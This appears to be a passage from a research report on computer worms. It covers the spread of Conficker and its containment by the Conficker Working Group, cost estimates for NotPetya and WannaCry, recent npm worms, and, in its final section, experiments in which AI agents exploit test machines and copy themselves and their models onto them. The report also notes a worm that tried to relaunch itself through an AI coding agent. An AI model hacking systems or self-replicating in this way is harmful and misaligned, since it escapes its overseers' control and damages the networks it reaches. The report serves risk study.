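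Unlike copies of the Morris worm, ChainDrop's copies could also help one another. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the worm could post lightly disguised stolen GitHub tokens in public, where other copies would search for them. ChainDrop also left files in programmers' projects that were meant to run it again when someone opened the project in VS Code, a code editor, or started Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Only the VS Code method worked in the sample Unit 42 studied.

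Unlike NotPetya, ChainDrop shut itself down on computers set to Russian. A check like this in NotPetya might have spared Rosneft, but it would probably also have spared many of the intended victims, since plenty of people in Ukraine used their computers in Russian.

Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports the combined monthly installs of the infected packages, which far exceed the number of infections. The best known, keyv, has about 154 million downloads a week, but its infected version was the current one for only about 100 minutes. At the usual rate, people would have downloaded keyv about 1.5 million times in that period, and many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions. Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 separate environments. The true total is certainly higher, because one company sees only part of the internet,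 but nobody has published a reliable count.

Woollacott (2026) reported in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that researchers had found a known version of Shai-Hulud in four new package releases in September. On 8 October, another variant infected a package from Tensorlake, according to Cross (2026) in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*. Trent (2026) calls the pattern "ordinary" in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*.

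These worms complicate the usual advice to install updates quickly. In 2025 CISA told programmers to stay on package versions from before 16 September, whereas the safest course against WannaCry had been to install the newest update. Waiting a day or two before installing is a reasonable compromise for most packages. It would have avoided keyv's infected version and still left plenty of time to patch against WannaCry. But it would not have protected M.E.Doc's customers, because the last altered update came out five days before the attack and the first more than two months before.

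## Conficker and why worms survive for years after they are contained

A worm can stay on hundreds of thousands of machines for years after people have contained it. Containing a worm means preventing further damage, for example by blocking its traffic or cutting it off from whoever controls it. A few people can sometimes do this from outside the infected machines, as Marcus Hutchins did when he registered WannaCry's kill switch domain. Removing a worm means deleting every copy and closing the hole that let it in, which has to happen on each infected machine and usually depends on the owner.

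Conficker appeared in November 2008. Within a few months, volunteers had taken away its author's control of most infected machines, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later.

### How Conficker spread

Conficker used a flaw in Windows that let it take over a machine without any action by the user. Microsoft issued a patch on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared on 21 November. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

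On 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing a monitoring system at the research institute SRI International, nearly all of them because of older malware. The number began to rise at 6pm, and by 9am it was 115,000. It had doubled at least every three hours, much more slowly than Code Red but still too fast for anyone to organise a response.

A second version, released on 29 December, could also copy itself onto USB sticks and into shared folders with weak passwords, so it reached machines that had been patched against the flaw. It infected computers at the UK Ministry of Defence and in the French and German militaries.

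Estimates of Conficker's size vary widely. The security company F-Secure put the peak at 15 million machines, which others thought too high. A year after the worm's release, the Rendon Group reported infections at about 6 million internet addresses, from which it estimated between 5 and 13 million infected computers. In 2011 SecurityWeek reported 4 million addresses a day, from which it estimated about 2 million computers. The conversions differ because there can be fewer addresses than computers, since all the computers in an office may share one, or more, since a home computer may get a new one every day. By SecurityWeek's ratio, the Rendon Group's 6 million addresses would have been 3 million computers.

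### A new list of addresses every day

Each copy of Conficker computed a new list of 250 web addresses every day and tried them all to get instructions from the worm's author. The addresses looked random, but every copy produced the same list. The author could compute it too, and had to register only one of the addresses to reach the whole botnet. Defenders could have taken over a single fixed address, but with this scheme they had to block all 250 new addresses every day.

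Researchers soon worked out how the worm generated its lists of addresses, so they could calculate future lists. Defenders who held those addresses could stop the author from using them, but they could not order the worm to delete itself, because the author had used encryption to make the copies ignore instructions from anyone else. WannaCry's makers did not take this precaution.

A third version, found in late February 2009, generated 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 national and other endings such as .cn and .info. Each copy tried only 500 of them. The longer list gave the defenders 200 times as much work, but missing an address did less harm. If the copies chose at random, about 1% of them would contact a missed address that day, whereas every online copy could contact one missed from the old list. Some defenders thought the longer list was a distraction and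 worried more about another new feature, which let infected machines pass updates to one another without using a web address.

### The Conficker Working Group

In late 2008 the security company FireEye had already tried to stop Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam, by registering the botnet's addresses before its makers could. FireEye could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and Srizbi's makers regained control.

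In January 2009 Microsoft asked Neustar, the company that manages addresses ending in .biz, to block the ones Conficker would use. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, waived its fees for those addresses. On 12 February the people who had joined this effort announced themselves as the Conficker Working Group. They came from software and antivirus companies, universities and registries like Neustar. By then they had registered every address on Conficker's lists for the next ten days. They pointed the addresses at sinkholes, servers that record each infected machine that connects but give it no instructions.

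The 50,000 addresses were harder to block. The group had less than three weeks to win over registries in more than 100 countries, and ICANN had never tried to contact all of them in an emergency. Some wanted a court order before blocking an address that someone already owned, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. But the vast majority cooperated. China's registry had already agreed to block the earlier lists, more readily than the group expected.

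Some addresses on the lists belonged to real websites. Southwest Airlines owned one that Conficker was due to contact on 13 March, and millions of infected machines could have slowed or crashed its site. The airline redirected the address to one of the group's sinkholes.

In March the group failed to register two or three addresses through human error, which was partly why nearly a million machines updated to the third version. On 1 April the group blocked the whole list, and nothing happened despite heavy media coverage.

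### What its members thought of it

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Conficker Working Group. All but one thought they had succeeded, at least partly, in slowing the worm and keeping its author from using it for a serious attack. They credited the cooperation of ICANN and the national registries, and said it helped that many of them already knew and trusted each other. They were much more critical of their efforts to clean infected machines, which some called an "absolute failure" and one thought the working group should never have attempted.

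They also complained that the US government took information and gave little back, and that contact with internet providers was haphazard. Looking back, they most often said they should have prepared for a longer effort. Most were volunteers with other jobs, and they could not stop registering addresses while infected machines remained. Some national registries later gave up blocking the third version's addresses.

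The members' claim to have prevented a serious attack is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knew what the worm's author intended. Several of them said a determined author would have found a gap in their domain registrations. The publicity may also have scared the author off.

### A large botnet that did little

Conficker's author is known to have used the botnet only once. In early April 2009, machines with the third version passed each other an update that installed one program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. The update bypassed the addresses the group had blocked, and then removed itself on 3 May.

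*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that nearly a million people bought the fake software, from a criminal ring that made $72 million. Conficker probably accounted for only some of these sales. Its third version was running at only a little over a million internet addresses that April, so nearly every owner of an infected computer would have had to buy the software for Conficker to account for them all.

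After that the infected machines mostly sat idle, though the worm still caused some trouble by trying to spread. At one law firm, old Windows XP machines with Conficker disrupted internet phone calls, according to eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*. Conficker's persistence did little harm because nobody was giving the worm orders. Someone in control of millions of machines could have done much more. The US Department of Justice (2026) described four botnets, with more than three million devices between them, whose operators and customers had carried out hundreds of thousands of attacks that flood a target with traffic.

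### How slowly people removed it

Each copy of Conficker carried everything it needed to spread, so it could keep copying itself without instructions from its author. The number of infected machines therefore kept rising after the Working Group cut the author off from them, and in a typical country it did not peak until late 2010, two years after the patch. An AI worm may not carry everything it needs to spread.

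Asghari and colleagues compared the decline across 62 countries using the sinkholes' records from February 2009 to September 2014. They used the average number of different addresses seen in an hour, because a longer count would include the same machine many times in countries where addresses change often, such as Germany. The hourly average misses machines that are switched off, but it works for measuring a rate of decline. They excluded India because many customers there shared addresses.

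After the peak, the number of infected machines in each country fell by a roughly constant percentage each week:

infected machines = H × e^(−γt)

where H is the number at the peak, t is the number of weeks since then, and γ is the rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009, or a fall of 37% a year. At that rate it takes about 18 months to halve the number of infections and almost ten years to eliminate 99% of them. The slowest countries managed about 23% a year and the fastest more than 50%. These are net figures, so people must have been cleaning machines somewhat faster than this while the worm infected others.

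Several governments and industry groups had set up national campaigns to speed up cleanup. Germany's identified infected customers, had their internet providers notify them, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Asghari and colleagues found that countries with such campaigns did not clean up measurably faster than the rest. If the campaigns had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still arise by chance more than half the time (p = 0.54).

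This is good evidence against a large effect, but only about half a dozen countries had campaigns, so the comparison could have missed a modest one. Staff of the German campaign also said much of the country's response to Conficker came before their centre opened in 2010. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands confirmed that they had passed Conficker data to internet providers. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous, in which case containing the worm made them less willing to help remove it.

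A machine that still has an old, harmless worm is often open to new infections. Asghari and colleagues compared the IP addresses of machines infected with Conficker with those of machines in GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, over six weeks in 2014. About 15% of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. Changing and shared addresses could inflate this figure, but a day-by-day comparison still found a 6% overlap, far more than one would expect if the infections were unrelated.

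### Why the copies remained

Unpatched machines were the main reason Conficker could spread so far. Asghari and colleagues found that, among countries with similar levels of technological development, those with high rates of unlicensed software had infection peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low rates. Microsoft offered security updates for unlicensed copies of Windows, but many people with such copies turned updates off because they feared an update would disable their software. Conficker made this worse by switching off Windows updates and antivirus programs and blocking access to security websites.

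Many owners also had no reason to suspect an infection. People noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded its hosts, but Conficker used little processing time or bandwidth. Warning owners did not always work either. Two North American internet providers said that some customers repeatedly ignored their warnings, while others cleaned their machines and were soon reinfected.

Computers were easily reinfected because Conficker could spread in so many ways. Someone who saved their files to a USB stick before cleaning a computer could bring the worm back with the files. In an office, one machine that had been missed in the cleanup could keep attacking the others. The Honeynet Project, a security research group, heard from organisations whose cleaned machines became infected again after a restart, and made a "vaccination" tool to prevent this.

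Finally, some infected machines had nobody looking after them. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, which means owners of infected computers were slower than most to upgrade or replace them. Asghari and colleagues suggest that some infections were on forgotten devices with built-in computers, which campaigns aimed at home users would not reach.

### Old worms still circulating

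In about 2015 the sinkholes still recorded more than 700,000 infected addresses, according to the internet data company DomainTools. If the median rate of decline continued, the nearly one million infected machines of 2014 would have fallen to about 250,000 in 2017 and a few thousand by the end of 2026. The true number is probably higher, because the machines that stay infected longest are the ones people are least likely to clean. The security company Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million Conficker infections in 2017, according to CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* (2017), but a full-year total can count the same machine many times.

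WannaCry is also still common. *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (Kaspersky, 2026) reports that 7.14% of the Kaspersky customers attacked by ransomware that quarter encountered WannaCry, the second-highest share for any family. The share was 5.87% the quarter before. These figures don't show how many machines have the worm, since one infected machine can attack many others. Relatively few machines vulnerable to WannaCry's exploit are still exposed directly to the internet. *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya* (Kopriva, 2022) found 5,565, though this kind of search misses machines inside company networks.

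Many of the surviving copies may be harmless in themselves. In 2019 Sophos described widespread variants of WannaCry whose payload no longer worked. These variants protected their hosts from the original version, though any machine that caught one was open to other attacks. Such copies probably last longer because owners who can still open their files have no reason to look for a worm.

Recent operations against botnets have also contained them before cleaning the machines. On 31 August 2026 the security company CrowdStrike and police in several countries cut the Sality botnet off from its operator. Sality dated from 2003 and had once included up to a million machines. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports that the operation isolated more than 15,000 infected machines. The malware stayed on those machines, and CyberScoop reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, a security non-profit,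 was working with internet providers to find and clean them.

Containment can also lapse. French police disrupted Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB sticks, in 2019. *850 тысяч компьютеров очистили, ботнет уничтожили* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the clean-up covered 850,000 computers. But in about 2024 someone began registering the web addresses that Retadup had used to get its instructions, and used them to install other malware on machines that still had the worm. *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Kaspersky has protected about 15,000 systems from the revived worm, most of them in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. Nobody has established whether its original author revived it.

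## How much damage the worms did, and what kept it from being larger

The most reliable cost estimates for any worms are about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry, and both are rough. The figures for earlier worms are much less reliable, and some are close to worthless.

### Why the early figures are unreliable

SoBig was an email worm that made infected computers send spam. Its most widespread version appeared in August 2003, and a congressional subcommittee held a hearing on computer viruses that November. In the opening statements, published in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Computer Viruses* (2003), the chairman said the August version did over $500 million in damage, while a colleague said SoBig had cost at least $3 billion. Halstead and Righetti found a figure of $30 billion in the same hearing, 60 times the chairman's $500 million.

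Even the lowest figure was poorly supported. Pethia, director of the CERT Coordination Center, gave it to the subcommittee in *Testimony of Richard D. Pethia*, but he had taken it from Business Week and other press reports.

Many of the highest figures came from mi2g, a British security company. In August 2003 it raised its estimate for SoBig from $5.59 billion to $7.05 billion in under two days, according to *Sobig Damage Estimate Increased* (2003). By early 2004 the SoBig estimate had reached $37.1 billion, and Network Computing reported that mi2g's estimate for the new MyDoom worm was even higher, at $38.5 billion. But a later list of mi2g's estimates, in the mailing-list discussion *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, gives $22.6 billion for MyDoom. The same list gives $11.5 billion for Mimail, or about $550,000 for each of the about 21,000 computers it infected by Halstead and Righetti's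 count.

mi2g kept its model secret, and critics argued that large figures brought it press coverage and customers. Its estimates imply that the yearly cost of major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. Over the same period, an annual survey of American organisations found that their losses from computer crime rose by a factor of only 1.6. The survey missed many costs, but it probably missed similar ones each year, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the total. If costs had risen at the survey's rate, Halstead and Righetti calculate, major attacks in 2003 would have cost about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. They would not be surprised if the estimates from before 2005 were at least ten times too high.

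The inflated figures are still in use. Halstead and Righetti's history of worms relies on researcher Tom Johansmeyer's list of major attacks, which puts the damage from SoBig at $65 billion and from MyDoom at $67 billion. Johansmeyer warns that nobody can verify these numbers. He chose the highest estimate wherever sources disagreed, partly to show that even the highest estimates put the risk lower than many people claim.

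The table leaves out mi2g's figures. Melissa's cost is the amount its author accepted in a plea agreement.

| Worm | Year | Hosts infected | Damaged data? | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | 1988 | 1,000–3,000 | No | Up to $10 million |
| Melissa | 1999 | About 100,000 | No | Over $80 million |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 500,000 to 50 million | Yes | $100 million to over $10 billion |
| Code Red | 2001 | 359,000 | No | None reliable |
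| Slammer | 2003 | At least 75,000 | No | None reliable |
| SoBig | 2003 | Over 1 million | No | $500 million to $30 billion |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 500,000 or more | No | None reliable |
| Conficker | 2008 | 3–13 million | No | None reliable |
| WannaCry | 2017 | About 230,000 | Yes | $1–4 billion |
| NotPetya | 2017 | About 670,000 | Yes | About $10 billion |

### What NotPetya cost

NotPetya is the only worm for which Halstead and Righetti found a cost estimate with a published method. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for firms the worm had hit. They found eight listed companies with usable records. The drug company Merck lost the most, $670 million, followed by FedEx with $400 million and Maersk with $300 million. The eight together lost $1.8 billion.

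Companies that bought from these eight made lower profits than unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. A conservative estimate of the customers' lost profits was $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. Companies that sold to the eight showed no significant loss.

The total of $9.1 billion, about $12 billion in 2026 dollars, could be too high or too low. If a customer lost sales to a rival, the rival's gain offset part of the loss to the economy. The comparison may count such a shift twice, because some of the gains could have gone to the unaffected firms in the comparison group. Some sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, which makes skin cream, reported that €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next.

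However, the study left out governments, hospitals, unlisted companies and every firm in Ukraine and Russia. About three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including Ukraine would raise the total to about $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also estimated NotPetya's worldwide cost from Ukraine's losses. The country's finance minister said the worm had cost Ukraine 0.5% of its GDP, or about $560 million, which is roughly $1,100 per infected computer. Scaling this up for richer countries gives a worldwide cost of only $2.6 billion. But the head of Ukraine's cyber police described such figures at the time as "rather arbitrary calculations". Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the study of company losses and settle on about $10 billion, which a former White House adviser had already given as the cost without publishing any calculation.

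### What WannaCry cost

Nobody has made a comparable study of WannaCry, so Halstead and Righetti used NotPetya to estimate an upper limit on WannaCry's cost. They divided NotPetya's cost by its estimated 670,000 infections, which gives about $17,000 per infection. WannaCry did less damage to each machine, so its 230,000 infections should have cost no more than about $4 billion.

The weak point in this estimate is the number of NotPetya infections, which comes from one anonymous security expert in Ukraine. He extrapolated from the companies he had helped. Microsoft saw only about 12,500 affected machines in the country, though it could not see all of them. If NotPetya infected half as many machines as the expert thought, each infection cost twice as much, and the upper limit for WannaCry's damage rises to about $8 billion.

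The lower figure of $1 billion is extrapolated from the losses of English hospitals, first to the rest of the NHS and then to the world. Halstead and Righetti call the assumptions behind it highly subjective. If the world economy had lost the same share of its output as the NHS lost of its budget, WannaCry would have cost between $4.4 billion and $68 billion, depending on the estimate of the NHS's losses. That range is surely too high, since the NHS was one of the worst-hit organisations anywhere.

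### What counts as a catastrophe

Laws and company policies on AI set very different damage thresholds for a catastrophe. Halstead and Righetti report that SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework for dangerous capabilities tracks those that could cause more than $100 billion in damage.

NotPetya was a catastrophe by the Californian threshold, and WannaCry probably was too. Counting both gives two data-damaging worms above $1 billion between 2009 and 2025, or about one every eight years. Few other attacks come close to that amount. A US government review put the cost of the theft of federal personnel records at $760 million and that of a large breach at the health insurer Anthem at $376 million. No worm has been a catastrophe by OpenAI's threshold, even on the most inflated figures for the early worms.

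Whether these worms count against the claim that weak programs can do only tolerable harm therefore depends largely on the choice of threshold. But any threshold in dollars understates harm in poorer countries. Ukraine's estimated loss of $560 million would fall well below California's threshold, although a Ukrainian official said that about 10% of the country's computers had failed in one day. A loss of the same share of GDP in the United States would have been about $100 billion.

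### Limits that came from choices and luck

Most worms did not damage their victims' data. Halstead and Righetti count only four that did among the 17 worms on Johansmeyer's list. Recovery is much easier when the files are intact, since the damage from network traffic mostly ends when the traffic stops.

Some of the earlier worms would have cost far more if they had destroyed data. The insurer Lloyd's has published scenarios for a destructive worm in which each infected computer costs about $2,600. At that rate, Conficker would have caused about $8 billion in damage if it had erased the files on 3 million computers, and $26 billion if it had erased them on 10 million.

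Code that erases files is easy to write compared with code that spreads, so when worms didn't erase files, it was mostly because their writers didn't want them to. Criminals who run a botnet have a lasting reason to keep their victims' computers working. Nobody knows why Slammer's writer didn't add a payload, and someone else with the same exploit might have added one.

A worm that destroys its host immediately loses a machine it could have used to spread. A worm can avoid this by delaying the damage, as NotPetya did for at least ten minutes. A longer delay would let a worm reach many more machines before anyone noticed, although Halstead and Righetti point out that it would make the worm harder to write.

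Mistakes limited other worms. SirCam, an email worm of 2001, contained code meant to fill the victim's hard drive, but a bug stopped it from working. WannaCry's kill switch was a far more important mistake. The security company Kryptos Logic estimated that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections within two weeks. That estimate includes repeated infections of the same machines, so the switch protected fewer computers than that.

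NotPetya's makers deliberately limited its spread because they wanted to hurt Ukraine, not the whole world. If they had made the worm search the internet for computers to infect with the NSA's exploit, as WannaCry did, it could have spread far beyond the networks of companies with Ukrainian offices. Halstead and Righetti think adding this kind of search would have been simple.

Both worms also attacked a flaw that Microsoft had already patched, as did Code Red, Slammer and Conficker. This looks like a pattern, since attackers can study a patch to find the flaw, and people who can find a zero-day themselves usually have more profitable uses for it than a worm. But WannaCry came after the patch partly by luck. If the Shadow Brokers had published the NSA's exploit in January 2017, instead of only offering it for sale, a worm made as quickly as WannaCry could have appeared before the patch.

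Luck also helped with recovery. A power cut in Ghana saved a copy of Maersk's data. Without that copy, Maersk would have taken longer to rebuild its network, and its customers would have lost more.

### How bad it could have been

Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have caused around $100 billion in damage in 2017. In one calculation, they assume that WannaCry had no kill switch and kept spreading.

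WannaCry had infected about 230,000 machines after seven hours, when Marcus Hutchins registered its web address. Suppose that the number would otherwise have kept doubling every 1.2 hours, and that 400 million machines were vulnerable because no patch existed. Another 12 hours would allow ten doublings:

230,000 × 2^10 ≈ 240 million

By then the worm would have infected 60% of the vulnerable machines, so most of its attempts would hit machines that already had it. The logistic model allows for this. At the start of the 12 hours there were about 1,738 uninfected vulnerable machines for each infected one, so the model gives

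400 million / (1 + 1,738 / 2^10) ≈ 150 million

Halstead and Righetti assume pure doubling and estimate the cost after 12 hours at $2.2 trillion, or about $9,000 per machine. Using the logistic figure instead would give $1.3 trillion. They think their own estimate is much too high, and saturation is only part of the reason.

The two main assumptions, a 1.2-hour doubling time and 400 million machines to infect, do not fit together well. The doubling time comes from the real outbreak, when many machines already had the patch. Without a patch, the worm would have found vulnerable machines more often, and infections would have doubled faster. If the patch had existed, far fewer than 400 million machines would have been vulnerable. With 40 million, for example, the logistic model gives about 34 million infections after the same 12 hours.

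The doubling time cannot have held for the whole outbreak either. At that rate the number of infections would have grown only 57-fold in seven hours, so WannaCry would have needed to start on about 4,000 machines. It more likely spread faster at first and then slowed. If it slowed because it was running out of exposed machines, the kill switch prevented less damage than these calculations suggest.

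The other main problem is the cost per machine. A company may have to stop work once the worm has infected 10% of its computers, in which case infecting the other 90% adds much less damage. Staff can also clean 100 million computers with the same method they would use for one million, so each computer should cost less to clean. And over 12 hours, people would have disconnected machines and installed patches. For these reasons Halstead and Righetti doubt that damage would have gone much above $100 billion.

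Halstead and Righetti's next two calculations start from NotPetya's effect on Ukraine. If the worm had cost the world 0.5% of its GDP, the total would have been $408 billion, but this relies on the finance minister's unverified figure. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers, as an official said it did in Ukraine, people would have had to replace 100 million. Halstead and Righetti assume $500 for each and give a total of $25 billion, but the correct total is $50 billion. This estimate leaves out all lost business.

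Finally, Halstead and Righetti use the Lloyd's scenarios, in which a worm arrives by email and encrypts files. In the mildest, it infects about 30 million computers at 250,000 companies and costs $85 billion. In the worst, it also deletes backups, reaches 613,000 companies and costs $193 billion. Lloyd's assumed that a worm could infect at most about 40% of a company's computers. That looks too low, because WannaCry reportedly infected 90% of the computers at the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica. Lost productivity and consumption make up most of the direct cost, but Halstead and Righetti could not determine the basis for Lloyd's estimates of how long and severe business interruptions would be.

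Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson had reached a similar total long before, in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004). They imagined state-backed attackers using a zero-day in a common Windows service and a highly destructive payload. Dawn reported that they estimated direct damage to the United States at $50 billion or more. According to Bradner (2004), their worm could infect as many as 50 million computers and delay the damage it did. On a laptop, for example, it could wait until the owner had connected to a company network behind the firewall before destroying the laptop.

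Weaver and Paxson assigned no cost to damage to home computers, so their estimate is conservative in that respect. Stuart Staniford, who had earlier worked with them on fast worms, thought the damage could be "substantially larger". But the worm they described has never appeared, and government-backed attackers have mostly used their zero-days for spying.

These totals are less consistent than they look, because the calculations behind them differ widely. Weaver and Paxson's figures imply damage of about $1,000 per computer, Lloyd's about $2,600, and Halstead and Righetti's estimate for NotPetya about $17,000. The number of infected machines varies just as much between calculations. A worst case of around $100 billion is plausible, but the methods are uncertain, so their agreement on a total of that size is not very strong evidence for it.

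### Limits that would probably apply again

#### Recovery and substitution

Companies can rebuild their computers and work without them for a while. When members of the network operators' mailing list discussed Weaver and Paxson's estimate, one objected that some people rebuild their Windows computers several times a year anyway, and doubted that a worm would add much to a cost companies already expected. This is reasonable for one PC, but a company that loses all its computers at once may also lose the servers and tools its staff need to rebuild them. Repairs are also only part of the cost. After NotPetya, Nuance, which provides dictation software to hospitals, spent $24 million restoring its systems and lost $68 million in revenue.

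Customers of an infected company can often absorb the disruption. Crosignani and colleagues found that the losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. These customers used cash reserves and bank loans to maintain investment and employment, and the companies they supplied showed no significant losses.

This protection would weaken if a worm spread much more widely. It worked against NotPetya because most companies were unaffected and could take over some of the lost business. A worm that hit most suppliers in an industry on the same day would leave their customers with no one else to buy from. Within one company, damage may grow more slowly than the number of infections, but across an industry it could grow faster.

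#### Differences between machines

Differences between systems also limit the damage. WPP, an advertising company, lost only $15 million to NotPetya, partly because it had never fully connected its systems. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 machine that WannaCry had infected. Modern security software can also detect unusual behaviour, such as one computer suddenly trying to contact thousands of others, even if the worm uses a zero-day. Halstead and Righetti therefore think that a data-damaging worm today would cost between $10 billion and about $150 billion, and that only a worm more complex than WannaCry or NotPetya could reach the top of that range. They admit that nobody can judge this well without knowing what secret attack tools governments have.

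#### Attackers' incentives

Most capable attackers have good reasons not to release a destructive worm. A worm that spreads everywhere draws police attention to the criminals behind it and leaves them with too many victims to negotiate with. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but after the attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic dispute, it arrested members of the group responsible. A worm can also infect computers in the country that shelters the attackers.

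Governments face similar problems. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, and a state that uses a valuable exploit in a worm can no longer use that exploit quietly for spying. Even North Korea, which has less to lose because few of its computers are on the internet, has made more money from targeted theft. WannaCry brought in at most a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

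The strength of these incentives is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti estimated a chance of about 4% that at least one skilled criminal or terrorist group would release a data-damaging worm in a given year, if it could. The median estimate was 60% among the cybersecurity experts they surveyed and 90% among experienced forecasters. Only four experts answered, but the gap is so large that nobody should rely heavily on criminals' restraint.

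Lone hackers have shown much less restraint. Halstead and Righetti attribute four to nine worms from 1998 to 2005 to individuals who may have wanted to cause destruction. There are also so many lone hackers that a few are almost certainly willing to cause it, and the main thing stopping them now is a lack of skill.

#### Fewer people who can write a major worm

The number of major worms fell sharply after 2005, largely because worms became harder to write. Microsoft improved its email filters and, in 2003, began issuing patches on a regular schedule. The next year it changed the update settings in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with current patches from 5% to 90%. Halstead and Righetti cite a study which found that malware took an average of about one month of a person's work to write in 2000 and ten months in 2018. They think the parts of WannaCry and NotPetya took at least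 a year of one person's work, at the skill level of a state agency.

The decline may look steeper than it was. Johansmeyer included a worm only if a public source claimed it had caused more than $800 million in damage. That threshold was easier to meet while mi2g was publishing its inflated figures, which may be why Mimail is on the list. Halstead and Righetti say they found no reason to think this bias changed over time, but their own account of mi2g seems to give one. Still, infection counts support a real decline. Several worms between 2000 and 2004 each infected more than a million computers, and no worm on the list did so after Conficker.

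Johansmeyer's list also stops in 2023, so it leaves out the npm worms of 2025 and 2026, whose authors managed without a rare exploit.

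## AI agents that work out their own way into each machine

Conventional worms carry their methods of attack. The Morris worm had four ways in and Nimda had five, and a machine with none of those weaknesses was safe. An AI worm instead works out an attack for each machine it reaches. Two groups of researchers built such programs in the first half of 2026 and tested them on machines they controlled.

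### A worm that plans each attack

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built their worm around an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. They have not named the model, but it came out in 2025 and runs on a single graphics processor of a type common in data centres. They did not train it further.

Small models are bad at long tasks because they lose track of passwords they found earlier, repeat attacks that have already failed and make mistakes in code. The researchers made up for this with a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what information it receives. This harness divided each attack into stages, such as finding a machine, getting in, gaining administrator rights and installing a copy. At each step, separate requests to the model produced a plan, checked it against earlier failures, chose one action and judged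 whether the attack was making progress. The harness also kept notes on each machine and supplied advice from a library when relevant.

The copies worked together. Those on machines too weak to run a model sent their requests to infected machines that could run one. Each copy reserved its target so that no other copy would attack the same machine, and the copies shared the passwords they stole. The Morris worm's copies neither reserved targets nor shared passwords, which is partly why they overloaded their hosts.

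The test network had 33 virtual machines standing in for a company's servers, workstations and smart devices, running several versions of Linux and Windows. The researchers gave each machine at least one known weakness. Some were software flaws, including the Windows flaw that WannaCry used. Others were setup mistakes, such as leaving a default password in place. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, and gave it no help after starting it on one machine.

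In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31 weaknesses, took full control of 23 of the 33 machines, or 70% of the network, and started a working copy on 20 machines, or 62%. Copies made further copies for five generations on average, and for seven in two of the runs. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure seems to be the share of identified weaknesses that it exploited.

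Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded. In two thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but written faulty code for it. The worm spread as far as it did because other copies tried again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time. But in an average run, about ten machines had still not been taken over by the end of the week, so some machines must have been much harder to take over than others.

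Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts on them. For two of the flaws, the researchers had given it a document with public instructions for exploiting them, which makes the result less impressive. Those two flaws also only let a program already on the machine gain administrator rights. The third let an outsider in, and the worm succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on it. Even so, this worm needed only written information to read, while a conventional worm would have needed new code for each flaw.

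The researchers conclude that small, free models can already drive a worm. That is true of the model together with its harness, which provided much of the skill. The model kept making errors when it had to install copies by itself, so the researchers wrote tools to do it. With those tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it took over. The researchers have sensibly withheld the details of the harness to avoid helping criminals, so outsiders can't judge how much of the attacking skill came from the model and how much from the people who built the worm.

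### Models that install a model

In those 15 runs, all the copies used one shared pool of processors, so the runs did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a new machine. In a separate test, it did so in 22 of 32 attempts.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, ran an experiment mainly to test this. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its harness there, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Each server ran a web application with one of four kinds of flaw. One kind let an outsider get around a security check, two made the application treat an outsider's input as instructions, and the fourth was a failure to check properly what each user had permission to do.

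The table gives results for the first kind of flaw, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Took over the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% |

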